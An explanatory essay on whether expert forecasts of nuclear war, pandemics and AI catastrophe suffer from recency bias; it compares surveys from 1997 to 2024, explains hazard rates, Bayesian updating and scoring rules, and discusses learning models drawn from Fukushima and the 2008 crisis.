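# Recency bias and the reliability of expert forecasts of catastrophic risk

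## What does it mean to say that a risk forecast suffers from recency bias?

A risk forecast suffers from recency bias when it gives recent observations more weight than they warrant as evidence. Experts can be accused of this bias when they raise their estimates of the risk of nuclear war, a severe pandemic or an artificial intelligence disaster soon after an alarming event. The accusation is hard to judge because the event may be good evidence for changing the estimate.

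After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American government raised its estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons from 5% to 10% and then, in late September, to 50%, according to the journalist Bob Woodward's account in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. American intelligence had learned of "highly sensitive, credible conversations inside the Kremlin" in which Vladimir Putin was seriously considering nuclear weapons as a way to avoid major battlefield losses. National security adviser Jake Sullivan stared at the assessment "with dread". Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'* adds that the administration had focused intensely on the possibility of very bad outcomes since the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The estimates alone don't show whether officials had learned something, were frightened, or both.

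### Forecasts, horizons and yearly rates

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, which must be described clearly enough for people to agree later whether it happened. The forecast also needs a horizon, the period it covers. Some forecasts are conditional, which means they give the probability of one event assuming another happens.

The American 50% was a conditional forecast. In Woodward's account, which *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites, it applied if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) gives a different condition, a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea. Under either condition, 50% was not the overall probability of nuclear use. If officials had thought that encirclement had one chance in five, that route would have contributed 10 percentage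 points to the total. Woodward attaches no condition to the earlier 5% and 10%. If they had none, part of the jump came from adding a condition, and only part from officials changing their view of the risk.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparable set of cases. There is little data for nuclear war, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict in eighty years. Kwong and colleagues doubt that even this case is very relevant to the present, since Japan did not know the weapons existed and so could not have been coerced by the threat of them.

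Forecasters still need a starting estimate. In March 2022, two weeks into the war in Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong competition record, pooled eight people's estimates of the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. One of the eight, Nuño Sempere, began with Laplace's rule, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n years a yearly probability of 1/(n + 2). He counted from 1953, his starting date for Russian nuclear weapons, and got 1/71, or 1.4% a year. That is about 0.12% a month, which he halved because he thinks the rule tends to overestimate. The pooled figure for a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the coming month was 0.067%, close to his 0.06%. So the war had moved these forecasters little, if at all, from a crude historical rate.

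The yearly figure in such a calculation is a hazard rate: the probability that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Anyone who wants to compare forecasts with different horizons has to convert them to a common rate first. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant h. The chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h)^n, and a forecast of p over n years puts that same chance at 1 − p. Setting the two equal gives

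h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A forecast of 10% over ten years therefore comes to about 1.05% a year. Dividing by the number of years works well enough here but not for large probabilities. A forecast of 80% over ten years comes to 14.9% a year, but division would give 8%. Small annual risks worry people because they accumulate over time. Bunn remarks that even a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of nuclear war "adds up", and the formula gives a 9.5% chance over a century.

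The assumption of a constant rate is questionable, because much of the danger in a crisis may fall in the next few weeks. The March forecasters themselves thought the situation would quite likely become less acute with time.

Different time horizons also make forecasts hard to compare in practice. By October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) had changed its estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London from about 0.01% in the next month to about 0.02% in "the next 1-3 months". The monthly risk doubled if the second estimate covers one month, but fell to about 0.007% if it covers three. The two figures alone therefore don't show whether the group had become more worried about London.

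### How evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the standard for revision. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not coming. If a forecaster starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and receives a report four times as likely to appear before a nuclear attack as when no attack is coming, the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

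The rule can also be used in reverse, to check a revision that someone has already made. Going from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. If we assume that the American figures answer the same question, a defender of the revision would have to believe that American intelligence was nineteen times as likely to pick up such Kremlin conversations if Putin was going to use a nuclear weapon as if he was not. Leaders who are bluffing or planning for contingencies also hold alarming conversations, so a ratio that high is open to doubt. Any argument about the revision should still be about this ratio, regardless of how frightened the officials were.

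Forecasters overreact when they revise a forecast more than the evidence justifies, and underreact when they revise it less. We shouldn't presume that people generally overreact, because *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes errors in both directions. When people judged from a short personality sketch whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer, they gave nearly the same answer whether engineers made up 70% or 30% of the group, so a worthless description led them to largely ignore the base rate. In problems about drawing coloured balls from an urn, people gave odds that fell far short of the correct ones, a form of underreaction that psychologists call "conservatism".

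### Recency and availability

Availability is a different fault from recency bias, although the two often occur together. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, use the term for judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They regard ease of recall as a valid clue, since frequent events are generally easier to remember than rare ones. But other things also affect ease of recall, which is why people in one experiment thought K was more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, when the reverse is true.

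An old disaster or near-disaster can still be easy to recall. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is still the first example that comes up in discussions of nuclear danger, often together with President Kennedy's guess that the chance of war had been one in three. Someone who rates the risk of nuclear war highly because that crisis comes to mind is relying on availability rather than recency.

A statistical model can also have a recency bias, even though it has no memories to search and availability therefore plays no part. Suppose an event has occurred once in eighty years, and that occurrence was last year. The whole record gives a rate of 1.25% a year, while a model that uses only the last ten years gives 10%. That model may well be biased, depending on whether the causes of the event have changed. If they changed a decade ago, the older years are a poor guide and it is reasonable to leave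 them out. If nothing changed, the model ignores seven-eighths of the relevant evidence. Giving recent observations extra weight is often sensible, and it becomes a bias when the weight is greater than the evidence justifies.

### Why a forecast may be high or rising

The explanation for a raised estimate that reflects best on a forecaster is new information. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), published by the forecasting platform, records that Putin placed Russian nuclear and missile forces on their highest combat readiness on 27 February 2022. A forecaster who raised an estimate that week could cite the order as a reason. How large a rise it justified depends on how much more likely a leader who means to use the weapons is to give such an order than one who wants to frighten his opponents.

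Overweighting recent events can raise estimates of the dangers they involve and lower estimates of other dangers, because attention moves away from those. In the United Nations' 2026 Global Risk Report, large-scale war rose 16 places from 2024 in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to materialise. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) quotes the report's warning that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, the report also cautions that some environmental risks had dropped down the list because they had become less visible, but were no less dangerous as a result.

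A forecast can also rise without anyone changing their mind, because the survey asks different people or asks them in a different way. A nuclear expert who reviewed Samotsvety's London estimate gave a figure about ten times as high. Much of the gap came from a disagreement about whether well-informed people would leave the city in time, and some came from the way the expert had combined other people's estimates. If a panel added more people with such views, it would report a higher number the next year, and a reader might mistake this for growing alarm.

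The wording of a question can also affect the forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that people tend to overweight a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and to underweight or ignore it otherwise. Merely asking about a remote catastrophe may therefore inflate estimates of its probability.

The remaining explanation is that the earlier forecast was too low and is being corrected. If people neglect remote dangers until something brings them to mind, a shock may prompt their first serious estimate. Covid-19 is a plausible example. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, point out that microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier. Someone who raised their estimate of pandemic risk in 2020 may have been correcting their earlier neglect of such warnings more than learning from the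 outbreak.

Recency bias can be hard to diagnose when an overreaction happens to correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the evidence supported 5% all along, but a forecaster carelessly said 1% and then moved to 5% after a vivid but uninformative event. The revision is an overreaction because the event didn't justify any change, yet the new forecast is correct. A critic who looked only at the new forecast would miss the bias in the revision.

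These explanations can all be true of the same group of experts, to different degrees. Saying that a forecast suffers from recency bias therefore means that it changed more than the evidence justified. If the evidence supports raising an estimate from 1% to 3% and a forecaster raises it to 10%, the forecaster was right to raise it but overreacted. The risk may have increased even if the experts were frightened, and they may still have been biased if they gave real new evidence too much weight.

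### Checking forecasts, and who makes them

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in 2022, but that one outcome cannot show that the 50% forecast was too high. Events with a true probability of 50% fail to happen half the time, and a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. It is also not clear what held Russia back. Kühn (2025) concludes in *The Fall Crisis of 2022* that, without verifiable evidence, all the major theories of non-use can explain the episode to some degree.

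Forecasters therefore look for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, those whose answers are now known. Kwong and colleagues observe that checking it for nuclear use would require a large number of attacks and near misses.

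Accuracy scores assign a number to each resolved forecast. Let f be the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the version Karger and colleagues set out, the Brier score is 2(1 − f)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. The logarithmic score is ln(f), which is also 0 at best but has no lower limit. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

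Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply on rare events. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 1.996 and 1.9996, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −9.2. Anyone who had said zero would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset. Karger and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring for extreme risks partly for this reason.

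Some scholars reject forecasts of catastrophic risk altogether. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that no estimate of likelihood is valid without enough past cases to generate a probability distribution. If that were right, nobody could accuse a nuclear forecaster of recency bias, because there would be no correct revision to compare with. The objection is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but governments still have to judge likelihoods. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, explained American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly by the possibility that the risk of Russian nuclear use "went from 5 to 15 per cent". Tetlock and colleagues argue more generally that people who set priorities among threats are tacitly judging probabilities.

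Two groups supply most of the forecasts in this debate. Domain experts, such as nuclear strategists or virologists, have professional knowledge of the risk in question. Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, usually in the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's average Brier scores in those tournaments were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

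That record is impressive, but it comes from questions that would resolve soon and whose outcomes specialists had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, the programme's best-known founder, and his colleagues wrote that nobody had tested whether its methods could produce teams able to forecast rare catastrophes, and that there were statistical reasons to expect smaller gains for rarer events. In 2022, Karger and colleagues nevertheless made an informed guess that superforecasters would predict such risks better than specialists, whom they suspected of raising more false alarms in line with their own theories.

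## Have expert forecasts of catastrophe become more pessimistic?

Surveys of nuclear experts show no clear rise in pessimism since the 1990s. Many experts believe the danger is growing, and the American public appears more worried than it was in early 2022. But the numerical forecasts come from different panels answering different questions. Where two questions are similar enough to compare, the later estimate is higher in one case and lower or about the same in the others. Forecasts about biological risk and AI offer even fewer comparisons.

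### What nuclear experts have forecast

In 1997 Philip Tetlock asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not just as a warning shot, over the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 11 proliferation experts gave a mean of 5% for 10 years and 29% for 50 years, while the other 23 people gave 13% and 30%. Later summaries sometimes attribute these figures to a 1988 survey as well, but in 1988 Tetlock asked only which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers.

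The 1997 numbers are rough. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. An expert who thought the ten-year risk was 4% had to say zero, and one who thought it was 6% had to say 10%. A mean of 5% could therefore come from a group in which about half said zero and half said 10%.

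In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then a Republican senator, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists whose opinions he valued. He did not claim to have a scientific sample. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, and no such attack occurred in either period. The ten-year mean was higher, at 29.2%, partly because four of the 79 people who answered thought an attack was certain.

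In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked fifty national security experts about a much larger event: a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War (roughly 80 million). PS21 (2015) reported a probability of 6.8%, over twenty years according to its summary but twenty-five according to its text. In an update a few days later, PS21 again gave twenty years and described the 6.8% as an average.

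Later work has repeated the confusion about this figure. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives PS21's median as 5% in the text and 6.8% in a table. The most likely explanation is that 5% is the median and 6.8% is some kind of average, since a few high answers pull an average above the median. The table also sets the horizon at 2030, only fifteen years after the survey, which gives a yearly rate of 0.45%. A 5% chance over twenty years is 0.26% a year, little more than half that rate.

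The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The institute offered payments for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Few participants changed their forecasts much. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert finished with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

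The organisers defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The domain experts gave this a median probability of 8% by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 4%. The two groups' forecasts were closer on nuclear war than on any other risk. However, only thirteen of the experts specialised in nuclear weapons (Williams and colleagues count twelve).

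Williams and colleagues ran a larger survey of nuclear experts in 2024. They emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional organisations, requiring at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Between March and May, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the main survey. They estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the public, originally recruited through Facebook advertisements, gave a median of 10%.

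The table converts these forecasts to yearly rates, assuming a constant hazard rate. The 1997 estimates are means and the rest are medians. For PS21, the table uses the 5% median and the twenty-year horizon.

| Survey | Event | Panel | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, 1997 | Use of a nuclear weapon in combat | 11 proliferation experts | 5% in 10 years; 29% in 50 | 0.51%; 0.68% |
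| | | 23 others | 13% in 10 years; 30% in 50 | 1.4%; 0.71% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 79 security experts | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 50 security experts | 5% in 20 years | 0.26% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, XPT, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 13 domain experts | 3.4% by 2050 | 0.12% |
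| | | 88 superforecasters | 1.83% by 2050 | 0.065% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 110 domain experts | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| | | 41 superforecasters | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| | | 401 members of the public | 10% by 2045 | 0.5% |

### Why these estimates do not form a trend

Experts' yearly rates jump in 2005, fall until 2022 and then double, mostly because the forecasts cover different events. One bomb in one city would have counted in the Lugar survey, while the XPT's definition required about 800 million deaths. The same person could give 2% a year to the first and 0.1% to the second without contradiction.

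Comparing surveys that asked about similar events is more informative. Tetlock and Lugar both asked about any hostile use of a nuclear weapon within ten years. The experts' mean estimate was 5% in Tetlock's 1997 survey and 29.2% in Lugar's 2005 survey, the largest increase between any two surveys on the list. But Tetlock's phrase "used in combat" suggests a war, whereas 67 of Lugar's 85 respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. They were surveyed three years after the attacks of September 11th 2001, which Lugar invoked in his introduction. That timing is a good reason to look for recency bias in his survey, but the results don't show whether his experts had learned something from the attacks or were overreacting to them.

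Later estimates for small-scale use are lower. In the XPT, the median probability that a nuclear weapon would be used and kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030 was 4.5% among four domain experts and 4% among 37 superforecasters. That is roughly 0.5% a year, close to the rate for Tetlock's experts in 1997 and about a quarter of the rate for Lugar's. Williams and colleagues asked separately about different kinds of detonation by 2030. Their median expert gave 1% to a deliberate one and 1.3% to one launched in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. Adding medians is not strictly valid, but the sum is about 0.4% a year. Expert estimates of some nuclear use therefore seem to have risen after 2001 and then fallen, and were no higher after the invasion of Ukraine than in 1997.

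For a very large nuclear war, the best comparison is between PS21's 2015 survey and the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues. The median probability was 5% over about twenty years in both. Since the threshold was 80 million deaths in 2015 but only 10 million in 2024, experts with unchanged views should have given a higher probability in 2024. If the two panels were alike, the equal medians would mean that experts had become slightly less pessimistic, despite the war in Ukraine.

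The superforecasters' estimates are odder still. In 2022 they put the yearly chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, at about 0.065%. In 2024 a smaller group of superforecasters put the yearly chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people at about 0.05%. The second probability should be larger, because any war that killed 800 million people would also kill 10 million. Some superforecasters may have become less worried after the crisis of autumn 2022 passed. The 41 who volunteered for the 2024 nuclear survey may also have already been less worried about the subject, or people may not adjust properly for the scale of a disaster when they estimate such small probabilities.

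Differences between panels could easily hide or create a trend, because experts disagree so much. A quarter of the experts in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more. This range is wider than the gap between the medians of any two surveys about large nuclear wars. Replacing a few dozen optimists with pessimists would move the median more than any event of the past thirty years appears to have.

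The panels differ. Lugar recruited well-known former officials, including a defence secretary and a director of the CIA. In the 2024 survey, the most common age group among the experts was 20 to 34. About 42% of the XPT's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in threats to human survival. People who gave high estimates for one risk in the tournament also tended to give high estimates for the others, so the results depend heavily on who chooses to take part. About half of the tournament's experts dropped out before the end.

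### Do experts think the risk is rising?

Experts usually say the danger has grown when researchers ask them directly. In PS21's survey, 60% thought that the risk of a great-power nuclear conflict had increased over the previous decade, and 52% expected it to increase further over the next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rising Nuclear Dangers* surveyed security specialists in the United States, Russia and Europe. Nearly all thought that worsening relations between Washington and Moscow had made nuclear use more likely, although they still considered it improbable.

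Survey answers that compare today's risk with the risk ten years ago are weak evidence that forecasts have risen. The respondents had not recorded a probability ten years earlier, so they were comparing a present judgement with a memory. They may also have been comparing different dangers. Nikolas Gvosdev of the US Naval War College said of the PS21 results that the emphasis a decade earlier had been on non-state groups in failing states, and that attention had returned to conflict between states. An expert could truthfully say that the risk of great-power war had grown while believing that the total risk of a nuclear explosion had fallen.

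Fear of nuclear terrorism had probably declined by 2015, even as concern about Russia and China increased. PS21's figures are consistent with this. Its experts gave a 17% chance that a non-state group would detonate a nuclear device within twenty years, or about 0.9% a year. Lugar's experts had put the yearly chance of any nuclear attack at 2.2%, when most of them thought terrorists were the more likely attackers.

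Forecasters disagree about how much recent events should count. Some participants in the XPT argued that the war in Ukraine and tensions between America and China had made the period unusually dangerous, and their teammates accused them of recency bias. In the 2024 survey, experts with high estimates often cited current conflicts and the weakening of arms control agreements, while those with low estimates pointed out that no one had used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

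### Surveys that repeat the same question

A better way to detect a change is to ask the same question at regular intervals, preferably of the same people. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts. Metaculus keeps some questions open for years, so anyone can track the community's forecast daily, although the people forecasting change over time.

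Even a repeated question can mislead if it has a fixed end date. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe is 0.25% and never changes her mind. In 2024 she should give about a 5% chance of one by 2045. At the start of 2035, with ten years left, she should give about 2.5%. If she still says 5%, her estimate of the yearly risk has doubled even though her forecast looks the same. A question about "the next ten years" avoids this problem because each survey covers the same length of time.

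The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveys geopolitical specialists about the decade ahead. *Global war fears rising among security experts*, a news report on its survey of the period to 2035, reports that 40.5% of respondents expected a war on several fronts among the most powerful countries. This figure is the share of experts who expected a war, not the probability of one. If every expert had raised their estimate of that probability from 30% to 45%, all of them would still say they did not expect a war. But if many experts' estimates were near 50%, a small change could turn a large minority into a majority.

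The same report states that 48% of respondents expected some country to use nuclear weapons within ten years, but describes that answer as conditional on a larger war breaking out. If this description is right, the figure cannot be compared with the unconditional forecasts from 1997 or 2005.

Rankings have a similar weakness. The World Economic Forum's annual risk survey and the United Nations report in which large-scale war climbed so sharply both rank dangers against each other. A risk can climb such a list because people fear it more or because they fear the others less, and its rank does not show how probable anyone thinks it is.

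The best-known repeated measure is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to express how close humanity is to destroying itself. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras discusses it alongside Lugar's survey and other analysts' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, and notes that these differ widely. A committee sets the Clock by collective judgement, with no time horizon or precisely defined event, and considers dangers other than nuclear war, including climate change. Moving the hands from two minutes to one does not mean that the risk has doubled. The committee's decisions record how worried one group of experts has been, but nobody can convert them into a hazard rate or check their calibration.

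### Has the public become more worried?

American public opinion seems to have changed more than expert forecasts. Williams and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from 28 February 2022 in which 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war was very or fairly likely within ten years. Statista published a survey from the first week of February 2024 in which 67% thought so.

The apparent doubling is uncertain because different organisations published the two results, and they may have sampled different kinds of people or treated undecided respondents differently. Either could account for part of the gap. The shock of the invasion does not easily explain the rise, because the first poll came four days after Russia invaded and its 34% already includes the public's first reaction. If the increase is real, it happened during the two years of war that followed.

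It is also unclear what probability "fairly likely" represents. Williams and colleagues mention a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The format of a numerical answer matters too. In a survey that accompanied the XPT, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages, according to a discussion of the tournament's announcement. A change in wording or format between two polls could therefore shift the estimates more than a war would.

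### Biological risk and AI

Lugar's respondents also gave a median probability of 20% to a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years, the same as for a nuclear attack. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance that engineered pathogens would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.01%. These surveys cannot show whether experts became more worried about biological catastrophe after Covid-19, because an attack with numerous deaths is so different from human extinction that the two numbers are compatible with almost any change in opinion.

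The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, at least in percentage points. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about five times the 0.074% they gave nuclear weapons. But the tournament collected forecasts only in 2022, and participants stopped updating them on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results therefore cannot show whether that release or anything since has made forecasters more pessimistic.

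## How far should a recent event move a rational forecast?

Even if a survey showed that the same experts had raised their estimates after a disaster, we would need to know how large a rise the disaster justified to tell whether they had overreacted. For a rare event, the justified rise can be very large, because forecasters have little other evidence to weigh against a new case.

### One event after eighty quiet years

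Suppose a catastrophe strikes at random, at a constant average rate that the forecaster does not know. A gamma-Poisson model describes how the forecaster should learn about that rate. The Poisson part gives the chance of seeing any number of events in a period if the rate is known. The gamma part is a distribution that spreads the forecaster's belief over the possible rates. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/b. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, treat these parameters as an imaginary record, as if the forecaster had already seen a events in b years. Learning then consists of adding the real record, k events in T years:

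estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + T)

A forecaster who knows almost nothing in advance can set the shape a at 1/2 and b at zero, which gives (k + 1/2)/T. After eighty years without an event, the estimate is 0.5/80, or 0.625% a year. That is about half of what Laplace's rule gives, so it is close to the figure Sempere reached by halving Laplace's estimate. If the event then happens in year 81, counting it is enough to nearly triple the estimate, to 1.5/81, or 1.85%.

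The jump is so large because eighty years without an event still leave the true rate uncertain. Before the event, the model's 90% range for that rate ran from almost zero to 2.4% a year, so 1.85% was already plausible. After the event, the range runs from 0.2% to 4.8%.

The size of the jump also depends on where the forecaster started. The estimate would double with a shape of 1 and rise almost elevenfold with a shape of 0.1, which suits someone who thought the event close to impossible. But a forecaster who has already counted nine events should raise the estimate by only about a tenth after one more.

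People who doubt their own model may have reason to move their forecasts even further after a recent event. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, contrast two estimates of the yearly probability of a major accident at a given reactor. The estimate is one in 10,000 when based on past accidents and one in a million when based on engineering models. For a fleet of 400 reactors, this means an accident every 25 years on average under the first estimate and every 2,500 years under the second.

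A regulator might give the engineers' estimate a 90% chance of being right and the historical estimate a 10% chance. An accident in the coming year is about a hundred times as likely if the historical estimate is right as it is if the engineers are. One accident would therefore raise the odds in favor of the historical estimate from 1:9 to about 100:9, which takes its probability from 10% to about 92%. The regulator's overall estimate of the accident rate would rise more than eightfold.

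### When the rate itself changes

These calculations assume that the rate of events stays the same. If it changes, as it may when states build new weapons, treaties lapse or engineers fix faults, forecasters should give older observations less weight.

A simple way to allow for this is to halve the weight of each year for every decade that passes. The weights then add up to 10/ln 2, or about 14.4 years, however long the record is. If the forecaster keeps the shape of 1/2, eighty quiet years now give an estimate of 0.5/14.4, or 3.5% a year, and an event raises it to 10.4%. After ten more quiet years, the event counts as half an event and the estimate falls to 6.9%. After twenty, it is 5.2%. With equal weights, the estimate would have fallen only from 1.85% to 1.65% in the first ten quiet years after the event.

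So an estimate that rises sharply after a disaster and then falls back can be the right response to a changing world, even though it looks like panic followed by forgetting. Giving recent events more weight is an error only when the world is more stable than the weights assume. But as the 3.5% figure shows, a forecaster who discards most of eighty quiet years cannot use them as evidence that the risk is low.

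How quickly should the weights fall? A short record leaves the estimate at the mercy of chance, and a long one fills it with outdated cases. If the true rate λ wanders at random, changing in a typical year by a fraction s of its own size, the effective record that best balances these errors is roughly

N = 1/(s√λ)

For a catastrophe with a rate of 1% a year that drifts by 10% a year, the best effective record, N, is about 100 years. A ten-year half-life would be best only if the rate typically changed by about 70% a year. For false alarms that occur ten times a year, with the same 10% drift, the best effective record is only three or four years. Heavy recency weighting therefore suits frequent warning signs much better than rare catastrophes. This is a rough guide, since it assumes that change is gradual and that the forecaster sees only the count of events. Someone with direct evidence of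 an abrupt change, such as a new type of weapon, has good reason to discount the years before it more steeply.

Reactor accidents show how much the choice of weights can affect a forecast. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how far the Fukushima accident of March 2011 should have raised the estimated rate of core meltdowns. They counted nine earlier meltdowns, beginning in 1959, and treated Fukushima's three damaged reactors as one event. The table gives their estimates per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

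| Treatment of the past | Before Fukushima | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Equal weights, with a starting estimate from an engineering study | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Rate follows a steady downward trend | 0.097 | 0.32 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years count more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times |

If all observations have equal weight, a tenth meltdown adds little to a record of nine. But equal weights assume that a 1960s reactor was as safe as a modern one, while the data fit a meltdown rate that fell by about 11% a year. In the model in the last row, old observations lose half their weight about every 3.4 years, a rate estimated from the data. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the yearly observations are independent.

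The 44-fold rise is still hard to believe. With the 433 reactors Escobar Rangel and Lévêque assume, it implies a core meltdown somewhere in the world about every 14 months, but their own list has none between 1989 and 2011. Their abstract mentions a factor of ten, which doesn't match their results. In the later published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), they claim only a "greater increase" than the simpler models give. They also found that the case for discounting older data gets stronger as the definition of an accident includes less serious ones. Even when the data favour giving recent years more weight, the estimate made after a shock can still be wrong.

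### Why beliefs may stay changed

If the underlying rate is constant, an estimate raised by an event should fall very slowly afterward. The forecaster who went from 0.625% to 1.85% would need another 159 years without an event to return to 0.625%. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why the American economy remained weak for years after the 2008 financial crisis.

*The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) models people who do not know how often economic shocks of each size occur. They estimate it from the record since 1950, using roughly a smoothed histogram. Before 2008, that record contained nothing like the fall in the value of business capital in 2008 and 2009. From the data up to 2007, people would have given almost no probability to capital losing more than a tenth of its value in a year. Two years later they would have given it about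 2.5%. Firms that fear such a loss borrow and invest less, and the model predicts a long-run fall in output of about 11%. By 2014 actual output was about 12% below its earlier trend.

The researchers then simulated the years ahead. When future shocks followed the distribution estimated after the crisis, the average belief thirty years later was almost the same as in 2009. With practically no more crises, the economy still stayed depressed for almost as long. Ordinary years contain little information about extreme ones, so people must see many of them before they have reason to think the crisis was a fluke.

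If people overestimate a danger because they remember a disaster vividly, their estimates should fall as the memory fades, whether or not they learn anything new. In the learning account, estimates change over time only as new evidence arrives. The accounts also differ on what should cause a large revision. People who are learning should revise their estimates more when an event is more unexpected. In the model, an economic shock of a size that occurs regularly barely changes beliefs, while one five times as large changes them a great deal. If such large shocks were common, another one would teach people little, though vivid memories could still frighten them each time.

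Financial markets provide some evidence that investors learned from the crisis. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate, fell back after the crisis, but the SKEW index, which measures the price of protection against extreme falls, remained high. From 2010 to 2015, option prices implied an 11.2% chance of a return at least 30 percentage points below average, up from 9.3% before the crisis. This rise of 1.9 points is close to the 1.6 points the model predicted.

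Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of this evidence. Option prices depend on how much investors dislike losses as well as how likely they think losses are, and it is hard to tell from economy-wide data which of the two has changed. A few years of high prices are also consistent with either a permanent change or one that slowly fades. Even a lasting change would not show that the original revision was the right size, because someone who overreacted in 2008 and never reconsidered would show a lasting change too.

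Starting the data in 1950 leaves out the Great Depression, which people knew about. The researchers tested whether this mattered by inventing a longer record, back to 1890, with a crash in 1929 and 1930 as severe as the one in 2008 and 2009. The lasting effect of the later crisis became slightly weaker. When they also discounted old data by 1% a year, almost all of that difference disappeared.

### When the event is not the catastrophe

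Most events that alarm forecasters are invasions, outbreaks or accidents that stop short of catastrophe, so forecasters cannot simply add them to the count of past catastrophes. How much such an event matters depends on its likelihood ratio, which forecasters often find easier to judge if they divide the path to disaster into steps.

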